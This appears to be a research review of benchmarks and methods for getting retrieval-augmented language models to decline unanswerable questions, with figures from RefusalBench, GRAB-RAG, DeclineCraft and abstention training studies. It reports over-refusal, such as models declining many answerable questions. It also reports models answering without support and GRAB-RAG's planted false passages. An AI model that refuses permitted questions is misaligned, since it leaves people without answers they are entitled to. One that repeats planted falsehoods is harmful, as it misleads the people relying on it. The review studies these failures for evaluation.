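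*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a single direction in a model's internal vectors that represents unanswerability. In one of its examples, the passage says that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. "Norman" is a decoy because it is an architectural style named in the passage, but it came before Early Gothic rather than after.

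If models do detect such gaps, better reading alone won't solve the problem, because they also have to act on what they detect. But a classifier can succeed by picking up on other signals. Chen and colleagues showed that many unanswerable questions contain giveaways, such as words that don't appear in the passage, and a model's internal vectors could easily reflect those. A stronger test would use questions without such giveaways and pair each one with both related and off-topic references. That could show whether a model detects the gap less clearly when the reference is about birth parents than when it is about parking.

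## How often do current systems answer when they should decline?

Published rates of answering when a system should decline run from 0% to 99%, depending on the model, what is missing from the references and how the model has to reply. Most of the evidence comes from four tests: RefusalBench, DeclineCraft, Chen and colleagues' test of twelve models, and GRAB-RAG (from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*).

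| Test | Models | References | How often the models answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | Mostly models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | One document, with a needed fact missing | 11.5% on average |
| | | Ten passages, with a needed fact missing | 56.9% on average |
| GRAB-RAG | Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Five passages without the answer | 0% to 1.0% |
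| | | Five passages, one altered to support a false answer | 41.6% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters | Passages that fall short of an answer | 40.0% to 99.3% |
| DeclineCraft | 27 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 | Five passages from an outdated wiki | About 30% on average, plus 13.8% premise denials |

None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna, but only to judge whether passages were sufficient, and a model that misjudges sufficiency might still decline when it has to write the answer itself. The canary study by do Rosario and colleagues tested products built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are closer to current models, but it included only 18 unanswerable questions.

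### Knowing when to refuse and knowing why

RefusalBench's "refusal accuracy" is the share of unanswerable cases in which a model refuses and also picks the right code for the reason. Muhamed and colleagues report a best score of 73.0% with single documents, from Claude 4 Sonnet. With ten passages, the best score was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 36.1%.

A model can refuse most unanswerable cases and still score low, because refusal accuracy counts only refusals with the right reason. GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable single-document cases, but only 54.1% of those refusals had the right reason, so its refusal accuracy was about 52% (0.957 × 0.541). The employee in the leave example depends mainly on the model knowing when to refuse, which is a separate skill from identifying the reason.

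Many of the wrong codes are fairly harmless. For example, the references might give only the leave that two colleagues took, which is the wrong level of detail. On single-document cases of this kind, the models refused about 94% of the time on average. They nearly always gave "missing information" as the reason instead of the wrong level of detail, but an employee would hardly notice the difference.

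The reason a model gives for declining matters more when the question has a false premise. For these questions, the models chose "missing information" 40% of the time. If a handbook states that there is no adoption committee and an employee asks which form the committee needs, the answer "the handbook doesn't name a form" leaves the employee looking for one.

For the question of how often models answer when they should decline, the most useful RefusalBench results are the average answer rates for each kind of flaw:

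| Flaw | Answered, one document | Answered, ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Request for an opinion | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 11.9% |

When given one document that lacks the needed fact, models usually decline to answer. When given ten passages that lack it, they answer more than half of the time. The extra passages may make the missing information harder to detect, but the tests also use different kinds of questions. The single-document test uses short factual questions, while the ten-passage test uses questions on subjects such as finance, health and law.

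Some of the ten-passage cases may also be faulty. A human expert checked 30 of the missing-information cases from that test, and 4 failed, a rate too low to explain a rise of 45 percentage points.

The models also often refused questions they should have answered. Among single-document questions, they wrongly refused about 34% on average, and GPT-4o refused 62.8%. These were the low-intensity cases, which had only minor flaws, and all the leading models had answered the original versions correctly. Some models, for example, refused financial questions about "banks" as ambiguous although the context made the meaning clear. GPT-4o's rate therefore measures how often it refuses over a minor flaw, and would presumably be much lower on questions without flaws.

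Models that rarely answered when they should have declined tended to decline too many questions they should have answered. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.78 on the single-document test. Much of the difference between models is therefore in how cautious they are.

### Missing answers and false answers

GRAB-RAG compares its missing and misleading conditions on the same 532 questions, which come from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

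In the missing condition, none of the five passages contains the answer. In the misleading condition, four passages lack the answer and one altered passage supports a false answer, for example by dating Mount Etna's last eruption to 1997 instead of 2017.

GRAB-RAG's main prompt tells the model to use only the context and to abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information. With this prompt, the three models answered at most 1.0% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition they answered 41.6% on average; 63% of those answers repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

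In the leave example, these models would nearly always decline if the passages gave only the rule for birth parents, but they would often answer "200 days" if someone had changed the adoption rule from 60 days to 200.

That second result is bad for the employee, but the models were arguably following their instructions. The altered passage contains enough information to answer, even though that information is wrong. Without any passages, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they had little else to rely on. The 41.6% is therefore better evidence of how easily a false document misleads a model than of a failure to notice missing information.

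The rate also varied a lot between the two question sets:

| Model | Natural Questions, misleading | HotpotQA, misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 43.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 19.4% |

The paper suggests that an altered passage often breaks the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, which makes the problem easier to notice. The models may instead have declined because a passage was missing. A HotpotQA question needs two supporting passages, but the misleading condition supplies only one, in altered form.

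An audit of 200 altered passages also found 26 that made no sense, including one about a conflict between Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery. Leaving these out barely changed the results.

### Why another test of missing evidence gives such different results

Chen and colleagues also told models to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but all twelve of their models answered at least 40% of the insufficient cases. The average was 63.6%. Here are six of the twelve, with the difference between the two answer rates in the last column:

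| Model | Answered, insufficient evidence | Answered, sufficient evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 87.3% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 70.3% | 16.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 88.7% | 27.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 88.3% | 39.6 points |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 81.7% | 41.7 points |

SmolLM2-135M answered nearly everything, so its 99.3% mostly reflects a tiny model that ignores the instruction. The results for Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 are harder to reconcile with GRAB-RAG, where smaller models answered almost none of the questions with missing evidence. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

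| | Chen and colleagues | GRAB-RAG, missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Twelve, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters | Three, from 3.8 billion to 8 billion parameters |
| Cases | 300, drawn evenly from six question sets | 532, from two question sets |
| What is missing | Often one needed fact or passage | All the listed supporting passages |
| What remains | Often part of the evidence, and sometimes the answer's text without its support | Highly ranked passages without the answer's text |
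| Instruction | Reply "unanswerable" if the documents lack the answer | Set the decision to "abstain" if the context lacks enough information |
| Reply format | A short answer of up to 24 tokens | A form with a decision, an answer, a confidence score and brief reasoning |
| Answered | 40.0% to 99.3% | 0% to 1.0% |

**The evidence left in the references** could account for much of the gap. Chen and colleagues' cases include near-miss questions and questions where only one step in a chain of facts is missing. In the leave example, the references might state that adoption leave is two-thirds as long as birth-parent leave, without giving the length of either. A model then needs only the length of birth-parent leave to answer, and may supply it itself. GRAB-RAG removes every supporting passage, so a model has less evidence to work from.

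RefusalBench supports this explanation to some extent. Its models could choose the same refusal codes in both tests, yet they answered 11.5% of the missing-information cases in one and 56.9% in the other. So the choice of cases can make a large difference even when models have an explicit way to refuse. But GRAB-RAG's missing condition wasn't trivial either, since it used the passages the search engine ranked most relevant.

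**The reply format** could also matter. GRAB-RAG requires the model to begin its reply with either "answer" or "abstain", which presents the two as equal options. The prompt with no rule about abstaining used the same format, and with it the models still answered at most 3.6% of the questions in the missing condition, except for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%. The explicit rule therefore can't be the main reason for the low answer rates.

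In the test by Chen and colleagues, the model has to decline by writing "unanswerable" instead of a short answer. They don't give the prompt's exact wording or explain how they counted refusals that were worded differently. If they counted "The documents do not mention this" as an answer, the reported rates of answering would be too high.

General caution explains less. With the explicit rule, the models tested in GRAB-RAG were somewhat overcautious, declining about a fifth of the questions even when all five passages supported the answer. But Llama 3.1 8B answered 89.4% of the fully supported questions from Natural Questions and none of those with missing evidence, which a model that simply declined often could not do.

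**The choice of models** may also contribute to the difference between the two studies, since no model appears in both. Size alone can't explain it, because some of the models Chen and colleagues tested are several times larger than any in GRAB-RAG.

Neither study ran its models on the other's cases or with the other's reply format, so the relative importance of these explanations is untested. A simple experiment would give the same models both sets of cases in both formats. If the answer rate on Chen and colleagues' cases stayed high even with the form, the remaining evidence would be the better explanation. If the form brought the rate close to zero, the reply format would explain many of the reported failures.

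Until someone runs that experiment, an operator shouldn't assume a model that passes one test will pass the other. A handbook assistant is likely to face both kinds of gap, since a search for the adoption leave rule will sometimes find nothing and sometimes find only half of it.

### With and without a search

DeclineCraft shows how the same models behave with and without references. Thakur and colleagues tested 40 configurations, each a model with "thinking" (extended reasoning) either on or off. Their average responses to the unanswerable questions were:

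| | Admits that it lacks the answer | Denies the premise | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 17.1% | 32.4% | About 50% |
| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 13.8% | About 30% |

Retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. In 33 configurations, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. One explanation is that retrieved passages can give a model a specific reason to decline, such as when the question is about copper horse armor and the passages list four kinds, none of them copper.

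The average hides large differences between models. These are some of the results with one search:

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 97.4% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
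| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.3% | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, these are the results without thinking.)

Accuracy doesn't reliably predict abstention here. Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy of all 40 configurations, but it correctly abstained on barely a third of the unanswerable questions. Someone choosing a handbook assistant by accuracy alone could easily pick a model that usually answers when the handbook doesn't contain the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained best, partly because it also declined about a fifth of the answerable questions.

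Gemma 4 31B seems to offer the best balance, but the test may favour it. Thakur and colleagues used the same model to check the questions and kept an unanswerable question only if Gemma judged that the retrieved passages didn't answer it. This removed some of the cases in which Gemma would have mistaken a passage for an answer, an advantage the other models didn't have.

Gemini 3 Flash also did much better on DeclineCraft than in the canary study, where it answered nearly every trial, often correctly from memory. DeclineCraft's facts are too new for the model to have memorized. The prompts and search systems also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's knowledge, but it is a reason not to treat abstention as a fixed property of a model.

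### Do larger and newer models do better?

Among the 20 open-weight models in DeclineCraft, larger ones tended to answer more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between total parameters and accuracy. The correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24 and not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, correctly abstained on 56.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 41.7% for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with thinking turned off.

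Release date was not significantly correlated with correct abstention either (−0.16 across all 27 models). That result holds only if premise denials don't count as abstentions.

These results don't rule out a link with model size. With only 20 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. Differences between model families could also hide the effect of size within a family.

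The other tests suggest that larger models sometimes do better. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model's answer rate was 16.6 percentage points higher when the evidence was sufficient than when it was insufficient. For the largest model, the gap was 39.6 points. Most of the increase came from questions with sufficient evidence, many of which the smallest model wrongly refused. On insufficient evidence, the answer rate fell only from 53.7% to 48.7%.

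Muhamed and colleagues found mixed evidence that larger models refuse more accurately, although they conclude that scale doesn't improve refusal. On single documents, refusal accuracy was about three times as high for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as for the 8-billion version. It rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the OLMo 2 family but stayed below 17% for every size of the older Qwen 1.5. A refusal counts as accurate only if the model also gives the right code, so some of the improvement may come from larger models choosing codes better.

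A larger model from the same family may therefore be somewhat more accurate about when to decline, but the choice of family can matter more. Replacing a small model with a larger one from another company could lead to more unsupported answers.

### Does reasoning help?

Most of the evidence suggests that more reasoning makes models worse at noticing that a fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which combines 20 question sets, found that training models to reason lowered their abstention by 24% on average. Its questions go well beyond RAG and include some that are ambiguous or have no known answer.

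DeclineCraft isolates the effect of thinking more cleanly, because 13 of its models can run with thinking on or off. Thakur and colleagues found that without retrieval, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13 and significantly raised it in none. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correct abstention fell from 45.0% to 6.7%.

With thinking, nine of the models switched from abstaining to denying the question's premise more often than they switched the other way. An employee who asked such a model about adoption leave might read "This company has no adoption leave" instead of "I don't know". The model may infer that something doesn't exist because it was absent from the training data, which is a bad inference about anything newer than that data.

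The overall effect of thinking disappears if these denials count as abstentions. The *AbstentionBench* result is harder to explain this way, because the benchmark's judge already counts at least some such denials as abstentions.

With one search, the effect of thinking varied by model family. Correct abstention rose in five of the six Qwen3 models and stayed almost the same in the sixth. It fell in all seven models from other families, including Qwen3.5:

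| Model | Correct abstention, thinking off | Correct abstention, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 44.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 15.6% |

Turning thinking on did help Gemini 2.5 Flash with the answerable questions. It attempted 96.0% of them instead of 78.7%, and its accuracy on them rose from 56.8% to 69.7%. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose only from 69.5% to 72.0%.

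Two smaller results suggest that reasoning makes little difference when a prompt already tells the model to decline. In RefusalBench, giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of thinking improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. In GRAB-RAG, asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient lowered their answer rate on misleading passages only from 41.6% to 37.8%, and they also declined more questions they could have answered. This reasoning is unlikely to expose a false passage, because a forged rule giving adoptive parents 200 days would pass the sufficiency check.

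## How can systems be made to decline at the right times?

An operator can tell the model when to decline, run a separate check before it answers, or use a model trained to abstain. All three methods reduce unsupported answers but also prevent some correct ones.

### Instructions and second passes

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tests the effect of this on the GRAB-RAG questions. The basic prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, and the stricter prompt adds that the model should abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.

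When all five passages supported the answer, this rule lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. In 378 cases, a model that had answered under the basic prompt now abstained. About 54% of those answers had been wrong, so the rule removed roughly 205 wrong answers and 173 correct ones, which is a reasonable trade for questions about a leave policy.

Where the evidence was missing, the rule changed little, because the models usually declined even without it.

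With a planted false answer in the passages, the rule lowered the answer rate only from 58.2% to 41.6%. The study therefore tries two checks against the model's own memory. The conflict check works like this:

1. The model answers from the passages under the stricter prompt. If it abstains, so does the system.
2. The model answers the same question again without any passages. If it abstains or gives a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the first answer.
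3. If both attempts produce an answer, a program compares their wording. The system keeps the first answer if the two largely match and abstains if they don't.

The contradiction check changes only the last step. A separate model compares the answer from memory with each passage, and the system abstains if any passage contradicts it.

| Method | Answered, planted false answer | Answered, five supporting passages | Wrongly declined, three supporting passages |
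|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Rule to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Rule and conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Rule and contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with five supporting passages.)

Both checks stop most of the planted answers, but they also discard far too many correct ones. Even with five supporting passages, the conflict check declined 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly under the rule alone, and the contradiction check declined 31.0%. The checks are only useful if the model's memory is reliable, yet without passages the models answered few of the questions correctly. For example, a model that confidently answers 84 days from memory, which is another employer's figure, would reject the handbook's correct figure of 60.

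The checks also have no effect when the model can't answer without passages. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions when given no passages, and in those cases the system kept its first answer. The same would happen with a question about one company's adoption leave, so a forged "200 days" would get through. The paper presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not methods to deploy.

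A second pass can also change the search instead of removing the passages. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) describes a method for systems that search several times while reasoning. The method reruns the process, each time with one random change: a reworded query, an instruction to treat earlier results as unhelpful, or a check of the final answer. The system's confidence is the share of reruns that end in the same answer.

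This signal improved two measures of abstention by about 5% over earlier methods, with about three reruns per question instead of ten. In the leave example, a reworded search might find the adoption policy and show that "90 days" is wrong. But if the handbook has no adoption policy, every rerun might find the rule for birth parents and produce the same answer, "90 days".

### A check before the model answers

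A separate program can judge whether the references are sufficient, so the answering model doesn't have to check itself. The simplest system declines whenever this program labels the references insufficient. Joren and colleagues argue against this design because models often answer correctly even when the references are insufficient. Their objection matters for a search assistant, but much less for a strict handbook assistant, whose operator doesn't want answers from memory.

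Their alternative, selective generation, combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. To measure confidence in open models, they sample 20 answers and repeatedly ask the model whether those answers are correct. They ask commercial models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each, then keep the answer with the higher probability.

To keep costs down, a smaller rater reads the references in chunks and labels the references sufficient if any single chunk is sufficient on its own. So it could miss an answer that needs the 90 days from one chunk and the two-thirds rule from another.

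A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, then estimates the chance that the model's answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficient)))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and fitting sets b, w₁ and w₂. The system abstains when the estimate exceeds a threshold the operator chooses.

Joren and colleagues compared this with using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, their method raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10% when the system answered only the safest ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of all questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label's fitted weight was zero, so it added nothing.

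Selective generation still has to produce an answer before deciding whether to show it. RINSE, a program by Chen and colleagues, judges the references before the model writes anything. It has three "readers", one for each of the ways in which they found that evidence falls short:

- The content reader cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match for each piece in any one source. The rule for birth parents would match "adoptive parents" poorly.
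- The span reader looks for text that could be the answer and measures how strongly it prefers that text to "no answer". The figure "90 days" might well mislead it.
- The latent reader runs the question and the five best-matching passages through a small Qwen model without generating text. It measures how far the model's internal vector points in a direction that separated sufficient from insufficient references in the training data.

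RINSE puts the three results on a common scale and adds them:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

For question q and references E, hᵣ is the raw score from reader r. Raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, so cᵣ corrects for this, and μᵣ and σᵣ are the average and standard deviation of the corrected scores. Suppose the related leave references score 1.5 standard deviations below average on the content reader, 0.9 above on the span reader and 0.2 below on the latent reader. The sum is −0.8, so the low content and latent scores outweigh the high span score for "90 days".

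RINSE was tested on pairs of sufficient and insufficient references from six question sets. It scored the sufficient references higher 83.7% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The best earlier method that runs locally reached 74.6%, and GPT-6 Luna reached 78.4% when asked directly whether the references were sufficient.

The comparison with GPT-6 Luna needs care because the model replied only yes or no, and giving both sides of a pair the same label earned half a point. If it did so on 40% of pairs, a score of 0.784 would mean it ranked about 97% of the remaining pairs correctly. Its main weakness here would then be failing to distinguish the two sides of a pair, rather than ranking them the wrong way round.

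RINSE did worst on the near-miss questions that people wrote for SQuAD 2.0, scoring 0.684 against GPT-6 Luna's 0.799. These questions are probably the closest to the one about adoptive parents, because their writers reused the passage's own words. RINSE did best on the new Wikipedia articles, scoring 0.973, but simple word matching scored 0.939 there. Word matching doesn't explain all of RINSE's success, because it scored 0.776 on HotpotQA pairs that tied on word matching, compared with 0.853 on all pairs.

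The check is usually fast. It took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU, while the twelve answering models in the same paper took 92 to 855 milliseconds to write a short answer. The slowest 5% of checks took 603 milliseconds or more.

### From a score to a decision

RINSE's 0.837 is a share of correctly ranked pairs, not of correct decisions. In use, the system has only one set of references and must compare its score with a threshold. A handbook assistant could do this as follows:

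1. If the score reaches the threshold, the model answers.
2. If the score is too low and the system may search again, it tries different words and scores the new references against the original question.
3. If the score is still too low when no searches remain, the system declines and names the missing fact.

Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the parking passages score −3.0. The system searches again for "parental leave" and finds the rule for birth parents, which scores −0.8. It has no searches left, so it declines. If the second search had found the adoption policy and that passage had scored 2.1, the model would have answered "60 days".

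The right threshold depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a correct one. An operator should set it using questions about its own documents, because scores may be higher or lower on other material.

Chen and colleagues tested RINSE as a gate in front of their twelve models, with a threshold chosen on training data:

| | Without RINSE | With RINSE |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, insufficient references | 63.6% | 51.1% |
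| Answered, sufficient references | 86.1% | 78.3% |

The gate stopped only about a fifth of the unsupported answers. It also cut the time spent generating answers by 13.3%. If 100 of every 1,000 questions have insufficient references, a gate with these effects would prevent about 12 unsupported answers and block about 70 answers to questions with sufficient references. If 500 of every 1,000 have insufficient references, it would prevent about 62 and block 39. A company whose handbook covers most questions would therefore need a lower threshold or a better check.

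A strict gate would also block useful partial answers, such as the 60-day figure when the references don't include who approves the leave. The system could instead pass the references to the model with a warning that information may be missing, although neither study tests this.

### Training a model to abstain

Training can teach the answering model itself when to decline. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) first sorts questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages supply it. It samples several answers from the model without passages, and counts the question as known if enough of them are correct. GPT-4o then judges whether the passages contain or directly imply the correct answer.

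This gives four groups of questions. For each group, the researchers pair a response that the model should prefer with responses that it should avoid:

| Who has the answer | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Model only | The correct answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer prompted by the passages |
| Passages only | The correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with or without the passages |
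| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the correct answer |

In the last row, even the correct answer is rejected, because a model with no support for it could only be guessing. If the references gave only the rule for birth parents, "60 days" would be a bad response even though it is the company's real figure.

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. In simplified form, the loss for one pair is:

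L = −log σ(τ × [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)])

Here p is the probability that the model gives a response, τ controls how much a difference counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response becomes more probable than the rejected one. A second term in the loss directly rewards producing the preferred response, and without it the model almost never abstained.

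They applied this to a version of Llama 2 7B that had already been trained to handle unhelpful passages but never declined to answer. Afterwards it declined 65.0% of the questions that neither source could answer. The share of all questions that received a correct answer or a proper refusal rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. Among questions that at least one source could answer, however, the share answered correctly fell from 70.2% to 63.7%.

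These labels allow the model to answer from memory. A strict handbook assistant would need "I don't know" as the preferred response in the "model only" row.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, don't write preferred responses in advance. Their model tries each question several times and earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method then compares each response with the others in its group:

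advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The model becomes more likely to give responses with a positive advantage. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Their average reward is −0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. If abstentions also earned −1, as in a simpler scheme that only separates correct answers from all other responses, the two would tie and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

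With retrieval, this training had the following effect on Llama 3.1 8B, measured on CRAG, the question set that also supplied the training questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Reward of −1 for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward of 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The improvement carried over to question sets that weren't used in training. On MuSiQue, for example, wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, while correct answers rose from 12.5% to 15.0%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 cut wrong answers on CRAG to 15.8%, but correct answers also fell, to about 50%.

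Some methods teach a model to decline far too often. Wei and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, an earlier method in which the model learns to reply "I don't know" to questions it never gets right. On school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the time and answered 2.4% correctly, compared with 83.0% for the original model and 84.6% for the TruthRL model.

Joren and colleagues also got mixed results when they trained models on data in which some answers were replaced with "I don't know". In some versions, they replaced answers only where the references were insufficient. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

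### How trained models do on DeclineCraft

Thakur and colleagues used their *Minecraft* questions to test three models that other researchers had trained to abstain (Abstain-R1 and two sizes of Trust-Align), along with each one's base model. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search had found the right passage for 91.0% of all answerable questions, so the model must have declined at least 47% of them despite having the right passage. Such an assistant would often tell an employee that the handbook has no answer when the answer was in the references.

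After training to abstain, all three models correctly abstained more often but attempted a smaller share of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moves models along the existing trade-off between the two without improving it. The trained models were less accurate because they declined answerable questions that other models answered correctly.

The result is less discouraging for training in general, because the test did not include Divide-Then-Align or TruthRL. In their own papers, both methods reduced errors by more than they reduced correct answers, and TruthRL increased correct answers when it had retrieved passages. However, neither has been tested on DeclineCraft's combination of new facts and closely related passages.

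### Does training teach a model to judge the evidence?

As noted earlier, Chen and colleagues object that abstention training teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge instead of how to judge its references. For example, suppose the references give only the 90 days for birth parents, and the company happens to give adoptive parents 90 days too. Under TruthRL's reward, the answer "90 days" earns a full point, although the references don't support it.

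As evidence, Chen and colleagues cite results on NeoQA, which uses invented news events that no model can remember. Four methods that judge a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. These results support the objection only indirectly, because the four methods measured the confidence or support of answers from a small model not trained to abstain.

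Sun and colleagues provide a more direct test. They repeated their training with labels based on only one source of knowledge, so that the model learned to decline whenever that source lacked the answer:

| Basis of the training labels | Correct, only the passages have the answer | Correct, only the model has the answer | Declined, neither has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages and model | 52.8% | 68.9% | 65.0% |
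| Passages alone | 41.7% | 43.4% | 77.3% |
| Model alone | 23.1% | 39.3% | 71.1% |

When the labels depended only on the model's internal knowledge, the model failed to use most of the passages that held an answer, as the objection predicts. Labels based on the passages alone gave nearly twice as many correct answers in those cases. The objection therefore applies only to abstention training that ignores the passages. However, basing the labels on the passages doesn't prevent a model from declining too often. According to Sun and colleagues, Trust-Align relies on the passages alone, and it still declined most of the answerable questions on DeclineCraft.

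Even a reward for correct answers can teach a model to judge evidence if the training questions concern private or invented facts. The model can't answer these from memory, so it will be right consistently only when the passages contain the answer. With public trivia, it can get the same reward from memory and ignore the passages.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using a separate sufficiency score in the reward. For a strict handbook assistant, a correct answer could earn a point only if the references support it, and declining could earn a point only if they don't. A lucky guess of "90 days" would then earn nothing or lose a point.

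The practical objections to training a model to decline are harder to answer. Developers have to repeat the training for every new model, and later training for other purposes can undo it. A company that rents a commercial model may be able to supply training examples, but it usually can't change the training objective. It can still add a separate check to any model.

### Models that notice a gap and answer anyway

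Some models may already detect that information is missing and only need to learn to act on it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models problems with a missing premise. A judge model checked whether each chain of reasoning mentioned the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned it in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%.

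Gu and colleagues trained these models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model first lists what the context provides and checks whether anything is missing, then writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The reward includes a point for consistency, so a model that calls a question unanswerable and then answers it doesn't earn that point.

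| | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed missing information | 45.3% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 72.9% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 88.5% | 21.1% | 72.4% |
| Correct on answerable questions | 91.8% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |

After training, the models almost always abstained when they detected a missing premise. They also wrote much less, because they no longer used thousands of tokens to work around it. However, their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. Prompting the original models to check for missing information before answering achieved part of the improvement, with abstention rates of 52.7% for DeepSeek and 65.8% for Qwen3.

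In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) got a similar effect from a single training problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. They made two copies of Qwen3-4B and told one to abstain if a question is unanswerable from the given information. They trained the other copy, which had no such instruction, to imitate the first copy's word choices on this problem.

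After ten updates, the trained copy abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions without any instruction, up from 47.0%. Giving the original model the instruction at test time raised abstention to only 74.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When Li and Gu restored the missing phone rate and trained on that version instead, abstention did not improve, so the gain depended on the information being missing.

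Another reply to Chen and colleagues is that one payphone problem can't teach a model which facts it knows about history or science, yet abstention improved on both subjects. The training more plausibly changed what the model does after it detects that information is missing. The text of the problem also left out the phone's initial rate, which the model couldn't have recalled from memory.

The choice of example matters, though. Four other unanswerable problems raised abstention to 80–83%, but two more barely changed it. Gu and Li led both studies, so the results are not independent.

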